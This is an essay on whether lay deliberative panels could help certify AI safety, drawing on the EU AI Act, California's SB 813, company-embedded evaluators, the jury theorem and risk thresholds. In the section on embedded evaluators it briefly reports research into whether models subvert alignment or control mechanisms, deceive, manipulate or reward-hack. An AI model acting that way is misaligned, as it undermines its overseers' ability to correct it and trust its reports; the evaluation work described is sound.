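# Can lay deliberative panels contribute to technical AI safety certification?

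## How lay panels and AI safety certification work

A lay deliberative panel is a group of non-experts who learn about a public issue, question witnesses, discuss what they have heard and make recommendations. Organizers usually choose the members by lot. Public bodies have run such panels for decades, on subjects including voting systems and genetically modified crops. AI safety certification is newer and less settled. It is a formal finding that an AI system meets stated safety requirements. The finding may come from the company that built the system, a public body, or an outside assessor that tests or audits the system.

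Opponents of lay panels argue that certification is technical work and that only technical experts should do it. Supporters reply that certifiers cannot avoid value judgments, especially about how much risk is tolerable, and that a group of citizens is better suited to make them than a group of engineers. Some supporters instead want panels because assessors and companies may grow too close, and outsiders with no career in the field could keep watch on them.

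The disagreement matters in practice in late 2026 because much of the system for certifying AI is unfinished. California passed a law in September that gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide what qualifies an AI auditor. The European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk AI, largely because the technical standards were late. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI developers, have begun to let outside evaluators work on their premises. There is also a proposal for a citizens' assembly on the pace of AI. But the Californian, European and company arrangements mostly bring in auditors, engineers and safety researchers, and none of them reserves a place for citizens chosen by lot.

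### The panel formats

Sortition, or choosing by lot, normally happens in two stages. Organizers write to thousands of random addresses to ask who would be willing to take part, then draw a group from the volunteers to match the population on age, sex, region, education and sometimes attitude to the topic. For Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, the organizers wrote to 30,000 households, just over 1,700 people volunteered, and 110 got a place. The second draw corrects for groups who reply less often, but it cannot correct for whatever makes a person willing to give up several weekends.

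Once the panel meets, members read briefing material and hear and question witnesses. An advisory group has often vetted the briefing and the witness list for balance. Members do much of their work in small groups with a facilitator, whose job includes keeping the most talkative members from taking over. Panel formats differ in what happens after these steps.

| Format | Members | Time together | Result |
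|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus conference | About 10 to 20 | Preparatory weekends, then a few days in public | One report on which the panel agrees |
| Citizens' jury | Usually 12 to 25 | A few days | An answer to a set question, with reasons |
| Citizens' assembly | Often 50 to 200 | Several weekends, often over some months | Recommendations, usually with a vote on each |
| Deliberative poll | Usually a few hundred | Often one weekend | Survey results from before and after; no joint report required |

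The Danish Board of Technology, an advisory body to the parliament, created the consensus conference in the 1980s by adapting an American medical format, in which a panel of specialists weighed the evidence on a treatment, and replacing the specialists with lay people. The panel has unusual control over its agenda. During the preparatory weekends, its members draft the questions they want answered and have a say in which experts to call. The experts then answer in front of an audience, and the panel withdraws to write its report. The experts may correct factual errors in the report but may not change its conclusions.

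The American political scientist Ned Crosby developed the citizens' jury in the 1970s, modeling it on a courtroom trial. The sponsor sets a question, called the charge, and witnesses with different views argue over it before the jurors, who can cross-examine them. A citizens' jury is the cheapest way to get a reasoned answer to a narrow question, but its dozen or two members are too few to represent a population statistically.

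Citizens' assemblies are bigger and slower. British Columbia's 2004 assembly brought 160 members together over most of a year to choose a new voting system for the province. Assembly members typically learn about the issue, then hear from interest groups and the public, before they deliberate and vote. An assembly's size makes it easier to include small minorities and to claim a public mandate.

The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the deliberative poll in 1988. Researchers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefings, have them discuss the issue in small groups and meet with experts, and then ask the same questions again to measure how their opinions changed. A regulator could use the poll to learn how many informed citizens would accept a given risk, but would not get an agreed text explaining why.

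### Six steps in a certification decision

Certification is a series of decisions, and a different person or body may make each one. Suppose a company wants to release a general-purpose AI model, and the worry is that it could help someone make a biological weapon.

1. Set the scope and the harms that count. Someone has to say whether the certificate covers the model itself or one product built on it, for which users, and against which harms. An assessor who looks at weapons and cyberattacks may leave out effects on children or on jobs.
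2. Choose the tests and the evidence. Candidates here include written questions about laboratory methods, attempts by specialists to get round the safeguards, and a trial comparing novices who have the model with novices who have only a search engine.
3. Run and interpret the tests. Testers must work out, among other things, whether a poor score reflects a harmless model or a badly designed test.
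4. Set the risk threshold, the level of risk above which nobody should release or use the system.
5. Decide. The certifier compares the residual risk, which is what remains after the safety measures, with the threshold, and then approves, refuses or attaches conditions.
6. Monitor and review. Incidents, new uses and updates to the model can all make an earlier finding out of date.

The steps do not have to follow the numbered order strictly. It is wise to set the threshold before the results come in, because otherwise people can set it to fit the results.

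Interpreting a test result is different from setting a threshold for it. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to extract forbidden instructions from the model, and all of them fail. By a standard rule of thumb, which divides three by the number of trials, they can say with 95% confidence that attempts of this kind succeed less than about 1% of the time. If 3,000 attempts all failed, the figure would be about 0.1%. More trials can't settle whether either rate is low enough, because that depends on how bad a success would be, who would suffer from it and what the public gains from the model.

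### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, comes closest to certification in the ordinary product-safety sense. Its heaviest requirements fall on "high-risk" AI systems. Some are used in areas listed in the Act's Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and the courts and elections. Others are part of products that EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices and lifts.

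Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider (the company that puts it on the market under its own name) must complete a conformity assessment. The AI Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as the process of demonstrating whether a system fulfils the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. It defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. One of the requirements is that the residual risk be "acceptable", but the Act sets no numerical threshold for this.

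Under *Article 43*, as published online by the European Commission, providers assess their own systems in seven of the eight areas in Annex III, all except biometrics. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants checks its own system and documents, with no outside body involved.

Biometric systems face stricter rules. The provider may assess such a system itself only if it has applied harmonized standards or the Act's substitute for them, called common specifications. If suitable standards do not exist, or the provider has followed them only in part, it must go to a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has designated. The notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. Providers can choose any notified body, except for systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, which a market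 surveillance authority assesses. The European Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, taking into account how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies to handle the work.

AI inside a regulated product goes through that product's own procedure, with the AI requirements added. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026) amended these rules. A manufacturer does not have to bring in a third party merely because its product contains a high-risk AI component, if the product's own law does not require one. The amendment also introduced codes that notified bodies must use to specify which types of AI they are applying to assess, including one for generative AI and another for emerging technologies, which include "Agentic AI".

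The Act's requirements are broad, so much of the detail will be in harmonized standards, which two European standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it fits the law, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities start by assuming it has met the matching legal requirement. The committees that draft standards therefore make many of the choices about tests and evidence, and perhaps set some of the thresholds, well before any particular system is assessed.

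Those committees have been working under time pressure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional shortcut: if a draft does well at the Enquiry stage, when national members and stakeholders can comment, the organizations skip the final formal vote and leave the comments for the next edition. One of the key texts, EN 18286 on quality management systems, was approved in June 2026, but CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalog entry for the standard, still marked it "Not Harmonized" under the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, gave October 14, 2026 as the date for the standard's entry into force. A standard of this sort governs how a company organizes its work but does not define how much risk is acceptable.

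The European Parliament and Council amended the law to delay its high-risk obligations, citing late standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. Obligations for the Annex III areas, originally due to start on August 2, 2026, now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start on August 2, 2028. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline. As of December 2026, the requirements against which a provider would assess a high-risk system are therefore not yet binding. Systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply will mostly be exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended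 for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the outset do not count as substantial modifications. The provider is also the first party responsible for monitoring, and market surveillance authorities provide a second check.

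All of this concerns AI systems in particular uses. The underlying general-purpose models, such as those that power chatbots, come under a separate chapter that has no conformity assessment. Their providers can rely on a code of practice that the Commission has found adequate, but the European Parliament and Council note in the amendment that such codes have limited legal effect and bring no presumption of conformity.

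### California's SB 813

California's Senate Bill 813 concerns those who assess AI systems more than the systems themselves. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, called it the first law of its kind in the nation and said it takes effect on January 1 (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

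GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text of the law as enacted. By January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must work out how an AI auditor can apply for designation as an "independent verification organization" (IVO), what criteria it must meet, and how it can lose the designation. At a minimum, the agency has to consider whether the auditor can assess the risks of an AI system and identify the metrics and methods behind its assessment, whether it has staff with enough technical expertise, how it handles conflicts of interest, and whether it is independent of the company under assessment. An IVO may accept payment from that company at market rates, but it may not agree to any payment that depends on the result.

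The scheme is voluntary, and developers do not have to hire an IVO or undergo any audit to release a system in California. The agency must state prominently that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI product. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit to a recognized standard is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

An earlier version of the bill, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and withdraw certificates from those that fell short. In a lawsuit over injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Legislators dropped both the certificates and the presumption. The remaining text sets up a system for recognizing competent auditors but includes very little about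 what happens to a model after an unfavorable audit.

The clause most relevant to lay panels requires the agency to convene working groups to gather stakeholder input on standards, procedures and criteria, and to report their findings to the legislature. Under the enacted text, their membership "shall include, but not be limited to" engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. A separate clause directs the agency to consult, "as appropriate", with any of a long list of parties, including consumer, labor and civil society organizations and any other stakeholders it considers relevant. The text reserves no place for randomly chosen citizens, but it does not prevent the agency from adding some, or from commissioning a citizens' jury and giving its report to the working groups. The agency has more than a year to do so.

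### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The arrangements closest to the most capable models rest on company promises. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones), had started to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's argument is that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this material and give the public their reasoned conclusions.

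Anthropic's terms for METR are fairly generous. In *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a report for a Ukrainian news site, Сизов (2026) says that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

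Funding is a weaker point. Anthropic also uses the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that Anthropic pays for the service itself, though the company says pooled or government funding would be better. Stanciuc adds that no standards exist yet for this kind of work.

OpenAI followed a month later with narrower agreements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, names four assessors, each with a defined task: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms. They also check whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can elicit it, and whether reasoning about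 it would be detectable. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site pilot to assess how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task).

Critics thought OpenAI had promised more. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access, and in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), AI safety researchers judged the program far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, largely agreed about the access but praised the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to do any of it. Nobody forced Anthropic either. These voluntary agreements came about in months,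 whereas legislation takes years, but the companies can offer less access next time.

### No general license for frontier models

None of these regimes is a general safety license for frontier models. An EU provider of a general-purpose model does not need a certificate before release. California already requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they approach safety matters such as the use of recognized standards, according to the legislative summary that GovBuddy reprints. This is a disclosure requirement, and SB 813 does not add a requirement to pass an audit. The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI choose tests, interpret results and publish their findings, but the companies still set the threshold and decide whether to release a model.

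A lay panel therefore has no licensing hearing to join, as it might for a new drug or a power station. It would instead have to work through an existing standards committee, the Californian working groups, or a company's process for deciding how much risk to accept. In the first two, its advice could shape the rules for many systems at once, at a stage when no single product launch depends on it. Inside a company, it would be much closer to the actual decision but would depend on that company for information and, unless someone else paid, for its budget.

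## The case for leaving certification to technical experts

Some questions in a certification decision have right answers that don't depend on anyone's values. In the earlier example of 300 failed attempts to extract forbidden instructions, the 1% figure holds only if the attempts were independent. If the testers tried one trick in 300 wordings, they know little more than they did after the first attempt. A certifier also needs to know whether real attackers would use other methods, and whether the safeguard will survive the next update to the model. People learn to answer such questions by building tests and watching them go wrong. A panel can learn from a briefing that badly designed tests exist, but it takes practice to spot one in a report whose writers missed the flaw.

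People rely on safety certificates, so a certificate is useful only if it is true. Certification should therefore go to whoever is most likely to get the answer right, since a fairer procedure does not make a faulty safeguard work. This argument does not assume that citizens are foolish or that engineers have good values.

### Two kinds of expertise

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans tried to work out who should take part in technical decisions. Their field had spent thirty years questioning scientists' claim to special authority. Collins and Evans accepted that accredited scientists should not decide alone, but complained that their colleagues had never said how far participation should extend and were close to erasing the difference between experts and everyone else.

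Their theory bases expertise on experience, and they drew its main distinction from their own fieldwork. A sociologist studying a group of physicists starts with no expertise in the subject. Long exposure may give the sociologist "interactional expertise", which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with the physicists and analyze what they do. Few fieldworkers ever reach "contributory expertise", which is enough to contribute to the physics. By this measure, a panel that has spent several weekends reading briefings and questioning witnesses has at best begun to acquire interactional expertise.

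Credentials matter less in this theory than one might expect. After the Chernobyl accident, radioactive fallout contaminated sheep pastures in Cumbria, in north-west England. Local farmers knew a great deal about how sheep and rainwater behaved on those hills, but government scientists were reluctant to listen to them. The sociologist Brian Wynne's study became a standard argument for "lay expertise". Collins and Evans reject that phrase because they see the farmers as experts without certificates, a small group whose knowledge was as specialized as the scientists'. If London financiers had bought the farms just before the accident and kept the farmers on as managers, they would have gained an owner's right to be heard, but the farmers would still have been the ones with the expertise.

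The equivalents for AI might be nurses who have worked with a triage system for years and know when it fails. An assessor should seek them out, since they probably wouldn't be chosen by lottery. Collins and Evans treat scientists outside their own specialty as members of the public, so by the same reasoning a certification board of distinguished physicists would be no better qualified than a citizens' jury.

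Advocates of leaving certification to technical experts draw their best evidence against wider participation from two safety tests in 1984. In July, Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board crashed a train at high speed into a flask used for carrying spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived, and the board's chairman told television viewers that this should convince them. In December, NASA and the US aviation regulator crashed a remotely controlled Boeing 720 carrying a new fuel designed to make fires less likely. Fire almost completely destroyed the aircraft, and newspapers called the fuel a failure.

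Specialists thought neither test supported the obvious conclusion. In the train test, there were no rails beyond the point of impact, where they might have pierced the flask. The flask's wagon also had no wheels, which might have dug into the ground and made the impact worse. In the aircraft test, the plane crashed harder than planned and a steel pylon entered one engine. Some passengers could have escaped the fire, and unburned fuel helped to cool the flames.

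These cases show that people can badly misread a dramatic safety test, and a public demonstration of an AI model refusing a dangerous request could mislead them in the same way. But the spectators in 1984 had no briefing and no opposing witnesses, whereas a panel would probably have heard about the missing rails. Collins and Evans also note that viewers seemed unconvinced by the chairman's account. They call this "discrimination", people's ability to judge whether a speaker is honest, consistent or self-interested without following the science.

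Collins and Evans would leave only part of the decision to experts. They separate a technical phase, where people have a say because they know something relevant, from a political phase, where people have a say because the outcome affects them. A survey or an appointed representative can stand in for the public in the political phase, but nobody can exercise a skill on someone else's behalf. In a later summary, they said their theory can be used to argue against both "excessive reliance on science" and unrestrained suspicion of experts.

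### Can numbers make up for expertise?

Supporters of panels have a mathematical reply, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, such as whether a safeguard would stop a determined novice. Each voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and the votes are independent. With three voters and *p* = 0.6, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. For 15 voters, the calculation adds up the chances of 8, 9 and so on up to 15 correct votes:

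P(correct majority) = Σ (from k = 8 to 15) C(15, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.79

Here C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* voters are right. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1. But if *p* is 0.4, the majority of 15 is right only about 21% of the time, and adding members lowers that probability.

| Voters | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time | 60%, but shared evidence misleads 1 time in 10 |
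|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 58% |
| 15 | 79% | 21% | 73% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 88% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 90% |

So the value of a majority vote depends on whether members are more likely to be right than wrong. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) argues that it may be a mistake to apply the theorem without particular evidence that the voters are competent. Panel organizers do not usually screen for competence. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, the organizer of an American public assembly on AI said that members did not have to pass a test before voting, though surveys would measure their knowledge before and after.

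The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2005), in *Group Judgments*, points out that a person's chance of being right can fall below one-half, worse than a coin toss, when they don't realize how little they know. His examples also show that a group's accuracy depends on the question. A group of 56 students estimated on average that a jar of 850 beans held 871, and only one student made a better guess. But when Sunstein asked law professors at the University of Chicago for the weight of the space shuttle's fuel, their median answer was 200,000 pounds, and the right answer was four million. Judging an AI model's safeguards is probably closer to the fuel question, since most people have handled jars and beans but few have ever tried to break such safeguards.

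The theorem also applies to experts. Five independent experts who are each right 80% of the time reach a correct majority about 94% of the time, well above the rate for the 15 lay voters. Sunstein cites a review of thirty comparisons in which combining several experts' forecasts produced 12.5% fewer errors than relying on individual experts. If a certifier doubts one assessor's reading of a test, the natural remedy is to ask four more assessors.

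The last column of the table shows a different problem, the shared briefing. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) consider an observer who knows that a defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors voted to acquit. The likely explanation is that the evidence was misleading, so the eleventh juror will probably get it wrong too. If the votes were independent given the defendant's guilt, the first ten would not help the observer predict the eleventh.

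In this model, the truth affects the evidence and the evidence affects the votes. The 60% becomes each juror's chance of reading the evidence as an ideal observer would. A bigger jury gets closer to that ideal reading, but the ideal reading is wrong when the evidence is misleading. If the evidence misleads one time in ten, no jury of any size can be right more than 90% of the time. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, even a unanimous verdict from an enormous jury leaves a 10% chance of error. A certifier who wanted 95% confidence that a safeguard worked could never get it from a panel reading that evidence.

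Deliberation adds to the problem because members share what they know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that this gives each person a wider range of sources but makes the members' sources more alike. The exchange may well be worthwhile, since a better-informed member has a higher *p*, but supporters can't count a panel of 100 as 100 independent checks on a test result.

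Dietrich and List's limit on group accuracy applies to experts too if they all read the same report. But experts can raise that limit by running a different test.

### Errors that grow in discussion

Sunstein argues that discussion can make a group less accurate. People hold back what they know because others have already spoken with confidence, or because they fear disapproval. Suppose the first person to speak on a citizens' jury is a retired programmer who has misunderstood an error rate. The others may defer to the programmer, and each one who does makes it harder for the next to object. In *Four Failures of Deliberating Groups*, Sunstein and Hastie (2008) say that individual errors are sometimes "amplified, not merely propagated". Sunstein adds that groups often become more confident and united after discussion, even when they are no more accurate. A certifier might then mistake the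 panel's agreement for evidence that its conclusion is correct.

Discussion can also push a group toward an extreme. Sunstein (2000), in *Deliberative Trouble*, argues that this happens because people adjust their views to keep their standing in the group, and because a group that already leans one way hears mostly arguments for that side. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010), in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, had liberals and conservatives deliberate separately and found that both became more extreme, even in anonymous statements. But a panel drawn by lot is not normally like-minded. Sunstein accepts that deliberative polls do not systematically polarize, and credits their moderators, balanced materials, mixed membership and lack of a group decision. Citizens' juries and consensus conferences usually have the first three, but they ask for a joint answer.

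This argument supports expert certification less than it first appears to, because Sunstein's leading examples of failed deliberation involve specialists: the CIA's assessment of Iraqi weapons and NASA's handling of the space shuttle Columbia. He also thinks the same pressures affect discussions of values. His remedies, such as having members write down their judgments anonymously before they talk, would suit a team of AI assessors as well as a lay panel.

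### Speed, confidential data and dangerous information

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a forum essay from August, takes the side of citizens' assemblies but rules them out for technical diagnosis. The essay sorts the possible work into four tasks:

- Articulating values, including how much risk society will bear. Assemblies suit this task well.
- Diagnosing a technical incident. This should go to specialists.
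- Choosing an emergency response. Officials must act quickly, but an assembly can help to set the limits on their action in advance.
- Reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Assemblies suit this task too.

Xiyue gives three reasons for leaving diagnosis to specialists: incidents need fast analysis and assemblies are slow, the work takes specialized knowledge, and sharing the necessary information could create new dangers. The argument is based on how assemblies work, and the essay offers no evidence of assemblies attempting a diagnosis and failing.

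Speed matters less in certification than in responding to an incident, since a standards committee may work for years, but it matters a lot for a decision on a particular model. OpenAI's outside assessors have six weeks to four months for their projects, and a citizens' assembly can spend that long on its meetings alone.

Lay panels would make confidentiality harder to protect. Anthropic lets six METR researchers see internal material that it won't publish, and the risk of a leak would be much greater with a hundred people chosen by lot. Some of the material is also dangerous. To judge whether a model's answers would help someone make a pathogen, panel members would have to read the answers or accept an expert's description of them. If they accept the description, they are judging the expert's credibility rather than the test. Redacted summaries would lower the risk of a leak, but panel members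 would still be relying on an expert's description.

Many advocates of panels concede much of this. The AI & Democracy Foundation's *AI is a complex, technical policy area. Shouldn't experts make the decisions?* (2026) describes deliberative processes as mostly for "normative or political decisions, not technical ones". It adds that the two can't be fully separated, and that randomly selected groups have a record of making good decisions even in highly technical areas.

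### Expert error and questions of value

The CIA and NASA cases show that experts can make the same mistakes as one another, and AI assessors who trained in the same places and use the same methods may do so too. In principle, a less accurate group can still help if its mistakes are different. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), a review of the mathematics, describes a 1992 result by Ladha that majorities can become more accurate, even if some voters are poorly informed, when the errors of different groups tend to offset each other. However, a panel that learns about a test from the assessors who ran it is likely to pick up their mistakes, so it would need other witnesses or other evidence to provide this benefit.

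Identifying the experts is also difficult. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Estlund argues that nobody can establish beyond reasonable doubt who is more competent, so people excluded from a decision could fairly object. Estlund is arguing against rule by a competent few, and his objection has less force for narrow tasks. A certifier can test assessors by planting flaws in a model and seeing who finds them, but few assessors of frontier models have a long record on such tests.

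The strongest objection to leaving certification to experts is that some of its questions are not factual. Collins and Evans themselves say this about sciences that have not yet settled. They would let specialists determine whether a genetically modified potato damages rats' stomachs. What to do about such crops in the meantime is a separate question, because the specialists do not have the answer yet and their view of acceptable risk may differ from the public's. The same applies to deciding whether a 1% failure rate in an AI safeguard is tolerable. The case for experts is therefore strong for running and interpreting tests, but much weaker for setting the risk threshold.

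An experiment could test even the strong part of this case, the claim that experts should make the technical findings. Researchers could collect old evaluation reports on safeguards now known to have held or been broken by attackers, and add a few reports with deliberate flaws. Briefed panels and professional assessors would judge each report separately. If the panels did as well as the assessors, or if adding their verdicts made the assessors' predictions more accurate, there would be little reason to keep panels out of technical findings. The wider claim, that experts should also decide whether to certify, would fail if equally competent assessors read the same results in the same way but still disagreed about approval because they accept different levels of risk.

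## The case for giving panels the value judgments in certification

Suppose two assessors agree on every test result for an AI model, and both estimate a 0.5% chance that releasing it would lead to a disaster. One would still approve the release and the other would refuse it. More testing is unlikely to bring them together, because they already agree about the model. They disagree about how bad the disaster would be compared with the good the model could do, and neither has special training in judging that.

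Supporters of lay panels mainly argue that when someone decides how much risk to accept, the other people who will live with the result should have a say. The panel would hear evidence about possible harms and benefits and advise on how safe is safe enough. It would not run tests or check statistics.

### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science call the underlying problem inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner made the classic argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, it makes sense to demand far more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that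 a batch of belt buckles is not defective, even though the statistics work the same way.

A certifier has to decide how much evidence to require before accepting that a safeguard works. For any set of test results, a stricter standard of proof lets fewer dangerous systems through but blocks more harmless ones.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists do not have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let others decide what to do. This would suit a lay panel, since the assessors could report their 0.5% and leave the decision to the citizens. But Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 0.5% has accepted the hypothesis that 0.5% is the right figure, and must have judged the evidence for it sufficient.

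In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas showed that value judgments enter research as early as the classification of data. Her example was a study in which pathologists checked liver slides for tumors from rats given dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Some growths were hard to classify, and pathologists who examined the same slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990 reported different numbers of tumors. Counting the doubtful growths as malignant lowers the risk of missing a real danger but raises the risk of a false alarm about a harmless dose. Someone who reads only the final tumor rate can't see how the pathologists classified the doubtful growths. AI testers make a similar choice when they grade a half-useful answer about laboratory methods as dangerous or harmless.

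In her later book, *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argues that values may influence how much evidence is enough but may not take the place of evidence. An assessor may therefore demand more trials because a failure could kill thousands of people, but may not pass a broken safeguard because the product would be useful.

### A threshold from benefit and loss

A simple formula shows where the value judgment enters. Let *p* be the probability that release leads to serious harm, *L* the loss if it does, and *B* the benefit of a release that goes safely. Count not releasing as zero. Release then brings *B* with probability 1 − *p* and costs *L* with probability *p*, so its expected value is:

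(1 − p)B − pL

Release is justified when this is above zero, which means that (1 − p)B must be greater than pL. Adding pB to both sides gives B > p(B + L), and so:

p < B / (B + L)

The right-hand side is the risk threshold. The two assessors at the start of the section could both be using this formula correctly, with different views of the loss:

| Loss if harm occurs | Threshold | Expected value when p = 0.5% | Decision |
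|---|---|---|---|
| 99 times the benefit | 1% | +0.5B | Release |
| 999 times the benefit | 0.1% | −4B | Withhold |

Experts can help with *L* as well as *p*. An epidemiologist can estimate how many people an engineered virus might kill, and an economist can estimate what a model would add to national income. But neither can measure how many deaths would cancel out a given gain in income, or whether the end of a way of life adds to the harm of the deaths. Whether the ratio is 99 or 999 depends on these answers.

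The choice of threshold also affects how much testing is necessary. If a certifier applied the same two thresholds to a safeguard's failure rate, the rule of thumb for tests with no failures would require ten times as many attempts for the stricter one. Testers who choose a sample size before anyone has set the threshold therefore partly set it themselves.

A company that sets its own threshold has a reason to set it too high. Suppose the loss to society would be 999 times the benefit, B, but the company would pay only a tenth of that loss, because it would go bankrupt or because nobody could prove who was responsible. If it received the whole benefit, its threshold would be B/(B + 99.9B), or about 1%, roughly ten times society's threshold of 0.1%. It could correctly calculate that releasing a model with a 0.5% risk was in its own interest. In practice the company would also receive only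 part of the benefit, which would lower its threshold, but there is no reason to expect its share of the benefit to match its share of the loss.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula adds up gains and losses without regard to who gets them. If a model saves office workers an hour a day and exposes everyone to a small risk of an epidemic, the total may be positive even though many of the people at risk gain nothing.

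It also leaves out consent. A patient who volunteers for a trial of a risky drug has accepted the danger, but someone who has never used an AI model has not agreed to the danger of what others might do with one. Many people think the second risk needs a stronger justification, even if it is equally probable. A panel cannot consent for everyone else, but its members can say what they would want in return for bearing the risk.

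Finally, the formula uses a single figure for *p*, however weak the evidence for it. Suppose the loss is 99 times the benefit, and assessors think *p* is equally likely to be zero or 1.8%. The average is 0.9%, just under the 1% threshold, so the formula favors release, with an expected value of 0.1B. But if a few more months of testing would show which figure is right, the company could wait and release the model only if *p* is zero. That would give it an even chance of gaining B, so waiting would be worth 0.5B, minus any loss from the delay. The formula omits this option because it compares releasing now with never releasing.

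A panel could discuss all of these matters, and they are a reason to ask it for more than a number. Turning such a discussion into a usable threshold is a practical problem, covered later with the tasks a panel could take on.

### "Judged to be acceptable"

Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act, in the final text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires that the residual risk of a high-risk system be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall, but it does not specify who judges this or by what measure. Article 9(8) does require providers to test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", but it leaves them to choose thresholds appropriate to the system's purpose. Since most providers will assess their own systems, the company selling the system will often decide how much risk is acceptable.

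In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, the legal scholars Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) criticized an earlier draft of the article, which required companies to reduce risks "as far as possible". A company can nearly always add another safety measure, so even this strict-looking rule, which seems to avoid weighing costs and benefits, leaves the company to decide when to stop. The draft gave no principled basis for that decision.

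They had evidence from medical devices, where European law used the same phrase. In 2010 the European Commission objected to a risk management standard that let manufacturers take cost into account. After the standards body clarified that European rules left no room for economic considerations, the organization representing notified bodies reported that manufacturers no longer knew when to stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised their clients to keep the economic analysis in a separate document, which left the value judgment in place but made it harder for outsiders to see.

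Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's version, which would have required that risks be "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and reduced as far as technically feasible, "involving when relevant, experts and external stakeholders". European lawmakers included technical feasibility in the final article but left out "reasonably" and the clause that would have brought other people into this judgment.

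In practice, much of the decision passes to standards bodies. Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubt that these bodies have the legitimacy to make it, since they consist largely of technology industry insiders and give civil society little room to take part. Companies may also look to one another for good practice. Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept, which Fraser and Bello y Villarino attribute to competition from OpenAI. If good practice means whatever the leading companies do, a commercial decision by one of them can change what counts as acceptable for everyone.

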